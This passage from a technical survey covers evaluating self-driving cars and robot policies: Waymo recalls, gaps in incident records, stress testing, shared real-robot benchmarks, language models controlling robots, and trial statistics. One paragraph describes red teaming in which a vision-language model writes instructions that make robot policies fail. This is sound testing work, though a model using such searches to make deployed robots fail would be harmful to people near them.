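Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows more clearly how a failure can return in a new form. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

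*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled the software in 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but it was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

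The June software could presumably handle the 13 incidents from the spring, or Waymo would not have returned to the freeway. If so, replaying known incidents wasn't a sufficient test, and variants the developers hadn't seen would have been a better one. The incidents also make Fail2Drive's altered construction sites look less contrived. Academic models failed at those sites in CARLA, and Waymo's system, which had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, has now failed at closed lanes too.

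Some remedies keep the car out of a situation without improving how it handles it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The interim remedy in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This protects passengers, but the software might still fail a test scenario with a flooded road.

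### What the public records contain

Each public source captures a different part of what goes wrong.

| Source | What companies report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | crashes with automated driving in use shortly before impact | no near misses, and no traffic violations without a crash |
| California collision reports | collisions, including minor ones, with a short written account | little about the software; many describe a human driver running into a slow or stopped car |
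| California disengagement reports | occasions when a test car's automation gave up control or the test driver took over | no evidence of what would have happened otherwise |
| Recall filings | a safety defect, its history and its remedy | no sensor data, and only defects judged serious enough |

Companies file the federal reports under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, the current rules give companies five days to report the most severe crashes and require monthly reports of less severe ones. A minimum level of property damage now applies to less severe crashes involving automated driving systems, and companies no longer have to send routine updates when they have nothing new to add. These changes reduce paperwork and duplicate entries, but the damage threshold excludes some minor contacts that could warn of a more serious crash.

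A larger gap is that a car can behave dangerously without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation in October 2025 after media reports. Because Waymo's cars were covering so many miles, the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. In a later email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, referred to a letter listing 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, none of which would have appeared in a count of crashes.

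The crash reports also depend on how companies describe their own systems. NHTSA warns that some have labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or vice versa. Companies can also leave out crucial details. Cruise's first reports on its collision with a pedestrian did not mention that the car had dragged her, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

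Disengagement counts are even harder to interpret. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads. The short descriptions of why the driver took over are more useful for building scenarios than the counts, but they rarely contain enough detail to reconstruct the scene.

On 28 April 2026, California broadened its rules to require companies to provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These records should capture more failures that end without a crash, which federal reports cover least well. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) adds that companies face a more rigorous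 requirement to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that their vehicles are safe enough.

Recall filings are the best public guide to why a system failed, but some explain more than others. In the filings on the pickup, the school buses, the construction zones and the flood, Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "not reported". The description of the defect sometimes explains the cause instead, as it does for the school buses, but in other cases it is vague. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with chains and gates to either how the software detected the object or how it responded, and a benchmark designer would want to know which.

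All these records start from a visible failure. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that saves data only after a failure will collect very little, because reliable systems rarely fail as a whole even when their learned components often make mistakes. A small delivery drone can't store everything, so it has to choose what to keep as it flies. Waymo's first known school-bus event shows why smaller signs are worth looking for. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. There was no citation, but Waymo found the event through its own monitoring.

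### Driving benchmarks based on crashes and rare events

CARLA's driving challenge took its original scenario types from a list of pre-crash situations that NHTSA published in 2007. The list sorts crashes reported to US police into 37 categories by what happened just before them, such as a driver losing control or a vehicle ahead stopping. This ties the benchmark to situations that cause real crashes. But the list covers crashes by human drivers, who make different mistakes from software. The categories are also broad. The Phoenix collisions would probably count as a vehicle ahead moving at a lower constant speed, which leaves out the pickup's angle.

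interPlan, released by Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues in 2024, starts from real traffic. It modifies recorded nuPlan scenes by adding things that ordinary recordings rarely contain, including construction zones, crash sites and pedestrians who cross without a crossing. The tested planner then drives in closed loop. Neither rule-based nor learned planners handled these scenes reliably, including planners that had done well on nuPlan itself. The roads and much of the traffic are real, but the designers chose what to add, so interPlan falls somewhere between designed shifts and scenarios drawn from incidents.

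Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, contains 4,021 segments of real driving, about 12 hours in all, selected for situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Models receive images from eight cameras and predict a path. Human raters have scored several possible paths for each scene, and a model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is fairer than measuring the distance from the path the driver took, because a rare situation may have several good solutions.

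However, the test is open loop, so a model's plan doesn't affect what happens next. The segments also show rare surroundings, which Waymo's software may have handled without failing. Someone could reconstruct the segments as scenes for closed-loop testing, but such scenes usually produce poor images away from the recorded path.

### Failed attempts by robot arms

Robot manipulation has no equivalent of the federal crash reports. The owner of a household robot arm doesn't have to report when it drops a plate. Researchers also tend to publish their robots' successes and either delete the data from failed attempts or keep it within the lab.

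A project called Oopsie Data is trying to change this by crowdsourcing a diverse dataset of failures in robot manipulation. Researchers at several universities are building it, and RobIn Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas, has announced that the dataset is open for contributions. Contributions from many laboratories should cover more robots, objects and rooms than any one group could. However, contributors choose what to send, and may prefer failures that are striking or easy to explain. If they do, the frequency of a failure in the dataset would be a poor estimate of its frequency in use.

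Most attempts in research laboratories happen during development, so many of the failures will come from policies that aren't yet reliable. Robots that already work in warehouses are more mature. Amazon's 2023 ARMBench dataset includes images and videos of a picking robot grabbing two items at once or damaging a package, recorded during real warehouse work with a very wide range of goods.

To turn a failed grasp into a test scenario, such as an arm dropping a wet glass, an evaluator needs the instruction, the starting positions, the camera placement, the version of the policy, the glass's weight and how slippery it was. A video alone doesn't provide all of this. If the friction is unknown, the evaluator can try a range of values and see where the original policy starts to drop the glass. The range that reproduces the failure becomes part of the scenario. Recordings from shared physical tests,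 such as RoboColosseum's published rollouts, could provide further cases.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Waiting for incidents is slow, and some of them hurt people. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures in simulation instead. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and researchers later applied it to self-driving cars. At each step t, a search program chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading. Let s_t be the state of the simulation, p(x_t | s_t) the probability of that disturbance, and E the set of states that count as failures. The program tries to find the sequence that maximises

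Σ_t log p(x_t | s_t), provided that the episode ends in E.

This is the same as finding the most probable way to fail. The program learns by trial and error. It receives a small penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a large one if the episode ends safely. The large penalty shrinks when the robot came close to failing, which guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failures.

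For example, suppose an episode has ten steps. One route to a crash needs a sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nine ordinary steps with a probability of 0.9 each, so its overall probability is about 1 in 2,600. Another needs five slightly odd events with a probability of 1 in 20 each and five ordinary steps, which gives about 1 in 5.4 million. The search should prefer the route with the sensor fault, even though each odd event in the other route looks less harmful.

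The result is only as accurate as the probabilities the testers supply. If their simulator gives every towed vehicle straight wheels, no search will find the Phoenix collisions. If it lets the wheels turn freely, the search may find thousands of similar collisions but can't measure how often they would occur. A search can also find failures caused by the simulator's errors, such as cans that fly out of baskets.

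Red teaming is a looser kind of search, in which people or models try to make a system fail. Karnik and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, had a vision-language model write new instructions for robot tasks and used the results to look for more instructions that caused failures. Policies that followed a benchmark's own instructions well often failed on the new ones. Such a method can produce hundreds of failures in the time it takes a fleet to encounter one, but many of the instructions may be ones no user would give.

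Recorded incidents and searches work best together, because a search can find which other conditions cause the same failure. Starting from the recorded pickup, a search could vary the angle and the speeds to find the smallest change from ordinary towing that still causes a collision. This would give testers a set of scenarios close to a real event, although they would still need an enormous amount of driving to estimate how often each one occurs.

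### Unfairness, secrecy and fixes

A test made from one system's failures is unfair to that system. Suppose two companies' cars are equally good and each fails in 1% of rare situations, but not in the same ones. If a benchmark consists of situations in which company A's cars failed, A will score 0% and B about 99%. This would also discourage companies from reporting failures, since those that did would look worse than those that hid them. Organisers can reduce the problem by taking equal numbers of incidents from several fleets and by leaving out each company's own incidents when they rank it.

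A stronger form of this objection is that some failures don't transfer at all. The conflict inside Waymo's school-bus software was specific to Waymo. But every car on US roads has to wait for a school bus with its stop arm out, and the January incident showed that a car can fail to do so for an unrelated reason. Organisers can test whether a scenario transfers by running it on several systems. If only the original system fails, the scenario is a regression test for one company and doesn't belong in a shared benchmark.

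Companies also have reasons to keep their logs private, since recordings can contain faces and number plates and can expose weaknesses to competitors and lawyers. For many scenarios, organisers may need only the positions and speeds of the road users, the layout of the road and the behaviour required of the car, which a company could release without images. Outsiders sometimes have useful recordings too. The bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so investigators had video that didn't come from Waymo. Still, without the original software, nobody outside the company can confirm that a rebuilt scenario triggers the same fault.

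Publishing a failure also makes it less useful as a test. The company fixes it and other developers train on it, so within months a good score may mean only that they knew about the failure in advance. But the closed-lane incidents recurred, which suggests that fixes can be narrower than they look, so new variants of an old failure may stay informative for some time.

Organisers could also store a copy of each system on a fixed date, wait for new incidents, and test the stored copies on scenarios built from them. In a recall of November 2026, for instance, Waymo described a car that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and then had a collision after the officer was briefly obstructed. A rival's software stored in October could not have been trained on that filing. The scenario would also need a closed loop, because the car has to remember an instruction from someone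 it may no longer be able to see. However, a single fleet's recalls supply only a handful of such scenarios each year.

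## Shared tests on physical robots

Robot arms have no public incident record like the one for self-driving cars, but a policy that runs on a real arm will encounter conditions nobody planned, such as fading daylight, gripper rubber that has worn smooth, or a cable caught on the edge of the table. Several groups now run other developers' policies on real robots, so that one shared test can expose many policies to such conditions.

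### What hardware adds and what it costs

Tests on real robots are easy to vary. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay on evaluation, gives the example of stacking blocks. A tester with a real robot can buy some blocks and put them in front of it, while a tester using a simulator has to model the blocks' physics and write a success check. The essay also argues that simulated problems are too clean because they have no sensor or motor noise. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which describes a fleet of real robots open to the public over the internet, argues that even a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular setup, leaves some factors out. For instance, a simulator's added noise often averages out over many grasps, whereas a slightly bent gripper finger causes an error in the same direction every time.

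After every episode on a physical robot, somebody has to put everything back. At three minutes per episode, including the reset, 1,000 episodes take 50 hours on one robot, while a simulator resets at once and can run many copies in parallel. Somebody also has to watch the arm and stop it before it hits the table. Grippers, cables and motors wear out, so a policy tested in the last week of a study may run on a slightly different robot from one tested in the first. Repeating a test in another laboratory is even harder. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) mentions the difficulty of reproducing a scene's layout and lighting, the upkeep of a large fleet, and manufacturing differences between robots.

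As policies improve, hardware tests take longer to provide useful information. Paxton (2026), in *Some notes on robot evaluations*, quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to get once models perform fairly well. Running 20 trials of a policy that fails half the time produces about ten failures to study, but if the policy fails only once in 50 trials, the same test will probably produce none.

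Some testers save labour by choosing tasks that need no human help. On armnet, a public website, anyone can submit a policy and watch a real pair of small robot arms make 20 attempts to press a green button and then a yellow one. The buttons spring back, and the box they sit on detects whether the robot succeeded. But a scene that always resets to the same state loses much of the variation that makes hardware tests useful.

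### RoboArena

Atreya and colleagues gave up on keeping conditions the same everywhere. They let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, and required only that two policies face the same conditions within each comparison. One comparison goes as follows:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for work, and the server picks two policies at random. The evaluator receives their network addresses but not their names.
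2. The evaluator moves the robot, arranges some objects in front of it and writes an instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from closely matched starting conditions, until they finish or run out of time.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one was better, and explains why in a few words.
5. The server stores the results and recordings, and combines them with all earlier comparisons into one ranking.

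Every laboratory used a Franka arm with a camera on its wrist and at least one more beside the arm, on a table that evaluators can move and raise. This setup produced the DROID dataset, on which all seven policies had trained. Developers run their policies on their own servers, so they don't have to hand over a proprietary model. The servers receive images of every scene, but evaluators can create a new scene for each comparison.

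RoboArena would quickly lose volunteers if a policy damaged a robot, so a specially trained evaluator first supervises each new policy in a few test scenes, ready to intervene. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run and can spend it on a comparison of their own policy at another laboratory.

#### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. Each policy has an ability θ, and the probability that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

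p(A > B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If A's ability is 1 and B's is 0, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the recorded preferences most probable.

This model assumes that every comparison took place under the same conditions, which is exactly what RoboArena doesn't require. If a task is far too hard for both policies, the evaluator's preference says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add T hidden groups of tasks. Group t has a difficulty τ_t and makes up a share ν_t of the comparisons, and ψ_A,t is the extra ability that policy A has on that group. The probability becomes

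p(A > B) = Σ_t ν_t σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)].

The first σ in the formula can be read as the chance that A succeeds at the task, and the square bracket as the chance that B fails. For the same two policies, with no extra ability on any group, a task of difficulty 0.5 gives a 39% chance that only A succeeds and a 14% chance that only B does. At difficulty 5, the chances are 1.8% and 0.7%. The odds favour A by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in both cases, but on the harder task only about one comparison in 40 separates the policies.

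An algorithm estimates the abilities, difficulties and shares from the preferences alone, so nobody has to label the tasks. The researchers choose only the number of groups.

#### How well the ranking agreed with other tests

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons, or about 29 for each of the 21 pairs of policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 episodes. They then ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these episodes and called this reference ranking the "oracle".

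The pairwise rankings correlated better with the oracle than did a conventional test with 17 standardized tasks and 44 episodes per policy. The version with task groups did best, ahead of plain Bradley–Terry and Elo, the chess rating method. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and more improved it further.

This check favours RoboArena, because the oracle came from the same scenes as the pairwise preferences, while the conventional test used different scenes. A stricter check would compute the ranking from six universities' results and measure how well it predicts results at the seventh. NVIDIA provides some independent support, reporting that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated benchmark RoboLab as on RoboArena.

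Preferences and progress scores also measure different things. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose the reasons for their preferences and recommend reporting both kinds of ranking. A fast, confident arm isn't always better for work near people, so a buyer would need to know why evaluators preferred a policy.

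#### What the ranking leaves out

RoboArena's scenes are new, but nobody measures how much they differ from the training data. A university bench with a mug and a bowl may closely resemble parts of DROID. RoboArena also doesn't pair its new scenes with familiar ones, so the results can't give a generalization gap. Nor does a ranking show how good the best policy is, because the gaps between the policies' fitted abilities would stay the same if every policy improved by the same amount.

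The data can still give hints about causes. Atreya and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe the lighting, clutter and type of task from the first image of each episode. Its task categories matched a human expert's about 95% of the time. A language model then wrote a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, with links to the episodes that supported each claim. Such reports can suggest that a policy does badly in dim rooms. But if dim rooms made up a tenth of the 612 comparisons, each pair of policies would have been compared in them only about three times. The laboratories with dim rooms may also have chosen harder tasks.

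RoboArena relies on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that they often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and that the leaderboard now flags models with few samples. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately gives random or misleading answers. The newest public data release on Hugging Face's *RoboArena* page dates from February 2026.

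### RoboDojo's standardized stations

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests on real robots repeatable. Their benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on three kinds of real robot. For the real tasks, they standardized the robot, workspace layout, lighting, scene resets and scoring. Developers connect their policies to these test stations over the internet. A common software interface lets the same policy run in simulation and on the stations with little extra work, and Chen and colleagues had connected 30 policies to it by July 2026.

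The simulated tasks test five abilities: generalization, memory, precision, completing long tasks, and following open-ended instructions. In one memory task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick a matching object from several that follow. The 12 generalization tasks vary the background, lighting, clutter and target objects. They place up to 25 distracting objects on the table, compared with at most ten in RoboTwin 2.0.

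Chen and colleagues also supply 100 demonstrations of simple pick-and-place movements with random backgrounds, lighting and clutter, to keep policies from overfitting to the default wooden table. The demonstrations don't show the test tasks, but for a policy trained on them, clutter and odd lighting are no longer out-of-distribution.

Standardizing the real stations makes failures easier to explain. If a policy succeeds one day and fails the next, the lighting is unlikely to be the cause. But standardization also removes much of the unplanned variation that real-world testing could include. A station with fixed lighting and a fixed layout is in effect one environment, so the organisers have to introduce any distribution shift deliberately, as they would in a simulator.

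Outsiders can't watch every episode, so it also matters who runs the stations. The non-profit foundation AI MMLab Club maintains the RoboDojo leaderboard and plans to govern it with academic partners and without commercial funding.

### RoboColosseum's plans

RoboColosseum could offer tests on more than 100 robots, including humanoids, Franka arms and small low-cost arms, in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation and to publish every attempt, including the failures. These details come from *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026), which summarises the announcement by one partner, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

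According to O'Shei, the evaluation hours and public recordings were still planned in early November 2026, and there were no scores yet. If the partners divided 10,000 hours equally, each environment would get about 71 hours. At five minutes per episode, including resets, that is roughly 850 episodes, enough to compare several policies in each environment. Whether the tests show anything about distribution shift will depend on how the organisers choose the environments and what they tell developers about them beforehand.

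Public recordings let outsiders check the scoring. *RoboChallenge* publishes videos of its official runs, and the PRM-as-a-Judge project's *Leaderboard* used them to rescore the same attempts with a model that judges a robot's progress from video. The leaderboard covers the Table30 tasks, with ten attempts per policy at each task. Scoring progress distinguishes a robot that dropped the cup at the last moment from one that never moved, while a success rate counts both as failures.

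O'Shei mainly values the recordings of failures as training data, because curated demonstrations rarely show how to recover when an arm slips or drops something. But once developers have trained on the recordings, the 140 environments are no longer unseen. The organisers could publish the recordings after a delay, or keep some environments out of the public release until they stop using those environments for tests.

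### General-purpose models take over the leaderboards

All seven policies in RoboArena's original pool were built to output robot actions. But by late November 2026, general-purpose language models held the top two places in the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many robot-control benchmarks. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, but about every five weeks since September. The odds were about 100 to 1 in favor of GPT-6.2 Astra over π0.

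Some of the most striking gains are on simulated benchmarks. *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a Chinese trade column from DoNews, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Results on real robots are more uneven. The SenseNova team's report on GPT-6 Astra lists near-perfect scores on several simulated benchmarks, but in real-robot trials the model failed to insert plugs and spent hours on simple tasks.

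Scores on RoboDojo-RC, a set of tests on real robots, depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Robocurve, a start-up that Y Combinator says has released an open-source framework for evaluating robots, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on the Tier 1 tests, which are now retired. On the hardest tasks, according to Playground, the top language model fully finishes about one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

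Most of that cost comes from failures. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a completed task costs c/p on average. With p = 0.1, $115 and 30 minutes per success imply about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the top model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, at $12 and about three minutes each, purely by failing less often. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of them. Both projections assume that progress on the hardest tasks will follow the index as a whole.

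#### Thinking time

Physical tests can't be paused while a slow model responds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of language models controlling several robot bodies, paused its simulator between calls to the model so that response time would not dominate the results. A real robot can stand still during a call, but a cup that has begun to slip will keep slipping until the robot acts.

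DoNews estimates that Fable 5.2 updates its plan once or twice a second, while the control loop that keeps a grip firm has to run 20 to 100 times a second. A dropped object falls 1.2 centimetres in a twentieth of a second and 1.2 metres in half a second, so a model that reacts twice a second is too slow to catch it. DoNews also describes an outside test in which a robot arm guided by a language model played a board game and dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times.

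One solution is to write the control programs beforehand. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on ACE-CaP-0, in which researchers developed programs with Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them without the model. A real two-armed robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded 92.1% of the time. The programs can react as quickly as ordinary software, but only to situations they already allow for. The robot can't get a new program from the model when it meets something new, so this design needs a separate test on unseen scenarios.

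#### Where specialised policies still lead

RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark unrelated to RoboColosseum, compared four general-purpose models with policies built for robots. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general-purpose models were far better at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than Paimon, a specialised policy, on tasks with complex movements, such as opening doors and pouring. Noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered every general-purpose model's score.

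The same tests show how much these models depend on feedback. When the testers stopped reporting how the robot's movement had differed from the intended one, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 to 58 minutes. In a small test, the full system solved all four layouts of a block-fitting task. Without a record of its earlier actions, it solved two and kept repeating the same failed attempt to place the block in the other two.

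Robot tasks may no longer be new to these models. The models control robots by writing code, so Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding ability predicted, on a scale where a 400-point difference means tenfold odds. Playground believes that companies have begun to train their models specifically for robot use, although its public data can't confirm this. If so, a robot arm on a table is no longer a new situation for the models, and a good score there is weaker evidence that they can handle new situations.

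### Robots' Last Exam

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, tests whether a model can do a whole piece of work, such as making milk tea or a latte or scanning a customer's goods. The exam takes place in simulation but is based on real jobs and workplaces. According to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), the team selected 5,070 candidate tasks using a database of occupations, then turned job descriptions into precise requirements with staff handbooks, recipes and videos of workers. The team rebuilt the workplaces from photographs and videos.

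The simulation includes liquids, powders, cloth, and machines that work as their manuals describe. For example, a barcode scanner registers an item only if the barcode is in the scanner's view. The team accepted a task only after a privileged expert had completed it.

In the first round, nine models each attempted 16 complete jobs once in each of two setups. In one, they moved a pair of free-floating grippers and a camera. In the other, they controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot with ordinary joints. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs with the floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. No model completed any with the robot body, which suggests that part of the difficulty is controlling a robot's joints, not only working out how to do a job such as making tea. Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens per job in the runs measured.

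The exam also tests 80 separate steps, each from a correct starting state. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these steps, but only two of the 16 full jobs (12.5%). In a full job, each step starts from the state the previous step left, so loosely packed coffee grounds can spoil the drink several steps later. If a job had five steps and the model had an independent 48.75% chance of completing each, it would finish the job only 2.8% of the time. The actual rate was higher, possibly because some jobs consist mostly of easier steps.

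The team ran a small hardware check on three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs and adjusted them in simulation. The same programs then succeeded 85.6% of the time overall on a real two-armed robot. Each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation. These results support the simulation's accuracy for those three kinds of contact, but the team did not test making a latte on a real robot, and small errors at each step could add up over a complete job.

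### Many places or identical stations

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of episodes at one laboratory and 40% at another, which has different lamps, a lower table, a camera further back and an evaluator who prefers difficult tasks. The lower score shows that the policy is less reliable than the first laboratory would have thought, but any of these differences could explain the drop. At a standardized station, the organisers could move only the camera and see whether the score fell. That test would not measure the effect of the lamps or the table, and the organisers would probably never think to test for problems such as a cable catching on the table's edge.

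Atreya and colleagues accept this limit and describe RoboArena as complementary to smaller tests that change one condition at a time. The two work well in sequence. For example, if evaluators at several sites see a policy fail with glass objects near a window, a standardized station can repeat the task with the same glass and a lamp in place of the sun. If the policy fails again, the organisers can vary the angle of the light. Otherwise, the cause is probably something the station holds constant.

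In a network of varied sites, each site could also run one common scene, with the same objects and instruction, alongside the scenes it makes up. If a policy does as badly in the common scene at one site as in that site's own scenes, the robot or camera there is a more likely cause than the evaluator's choice of tasks. Equipment at standardized stations ages, so running one unchanged policy on them every week would show whether the stations themselves had drifted.

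Neither arrangement covers the most dangerous shifts well. RoboArena removes policies that might damage a robot before ordinary evaluators test them, and no responsible laboratory would put a child within reach of a robot arm holding a knife. Organisers have to test those scenarios with dummies and props or in simulation. The other results also depend on which tasks evaluators choose, since a volunteer with only an hour is more likely to set out blocks and cups than a full pan of soup.

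## How many trials are enough, and whether simulation predicts reality

A robot arm that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but an arm with a true rate of 75% would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. Simulation can supply thousands more trials, but these help only if simulated success rates predict real ones.

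### The uncertainty in a success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a success rate p̂ measured in n independent trials, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 18 successes in 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 77% to 103%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the Wilson interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

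The interval accounts only for chance variation in these trials. If all 20 took place in one kitchen, the interval gives no information about other kitchens. More attempts in the same scenes don't fix this, as Gläßer and colleagues' formula for the KALLAX shelves showed.

Even large simulated tests can fail to show which of two policies is better. On the RoboLab leaderboard, NVIDIA lists the policies π0.5 and VoLo as tied, with 336 and 339 successes in 1,200 episodes each. If the episodes are independent, the difference of 0.25 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Two other policies, Cosmic and HiDream-O1-Embodied, have different ranks, with 508 and 479 successes, but their difference of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 2.0, so it could also be chance.

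### Comparing two policies in the same scenarios

Testers can tell which of two policies is better with fewer runs by giving both the same scenarios. Suppose policies A and B attempt the same 100 scenarios. Both succeed in 55, both fail in 30, only A succeeds in 12, and only B succeeds in 3. A's success rate is 67% and B's is 58%.

The 85 scenarios with matching results don't favour either policy. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 15 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only 3.5% of the time. If the testers had used a different set of 100 scenarios for each policy, the 9-point difference would have had a standard error of 6.8 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 19% of the time. Running both policies on the same scenarios reduces the standard error to 3.8 points. Separate tests would need about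 330 scenarios per policy to get a standard error that small.

Running both policies on the same scenarios reduces the number of trials needed because, as with the shared KALLAX shelves, it removes differences in scenario difficulty from the comparison. If the two policies' results were uncorrelated across scenarios, pairing would not reduce the number of trials. RoboArena also runs both policies on the same scene, and Fail2Drive tests one policy on pairs of ordinary and altered routes. On hardware, testers should randomise which policy goes first, in case the robot or the lighting changes between runs.

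#### Stopping early

Checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as one policy looks clearly better makes a false winner more likely. If testers run an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a winner about 14% of the time even when the policies are equally good.

A sequential test uses a threshold that stays valid however often the testers check the results. For example, to compare policies A and B, they can track the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of the results so far if A wins 80% of the scenarios where the policies' outcomes differ, and the second is the probability of the same results if A wins half. Each win for A multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each win for B by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the policies are equally good, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching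 20, so the testers can stop and choose A once it does.

Seven straight wins for A are enough to reach the threshold. A result of 12 to 3 gives a ratio of about 18, just short of it, although the same result was significant in the test with a fixed number of scenarios. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The testers also have to set the 80% figure before they start. Badithela and colleagues point to sequential methods designed for robot policies, which reduce the number of hardware trials while controlling the error rate.

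### Failures too rare to count

A robot that has never failed in testing may still fail too often for use. If its failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 hours on one robot at three minutes per trial, including resets. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 4,700 trials in all. A car fleet that drives two million miles a week would need 30 million miles without a failure, or 15 weeks, to show a rate below one failure in 10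 million miles.

The trials have to be independent and come from the conditions of use. If the simulator is deterministic, running 100 fixed scenarios 30 times each provides only 100 trials' worth of evidence. The policy also has to stay the same, so after a software update the old trials count only if the developers can show that the change didn't affect the behaviour in question.

#### Importance sampling

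Testers can learn about rare failures faster by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then correcting for this with weights. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F_i be 1 if the robot fails in episode i and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate in use is

(1/n) Σ_i F_i p(x_i)/q(x_i).

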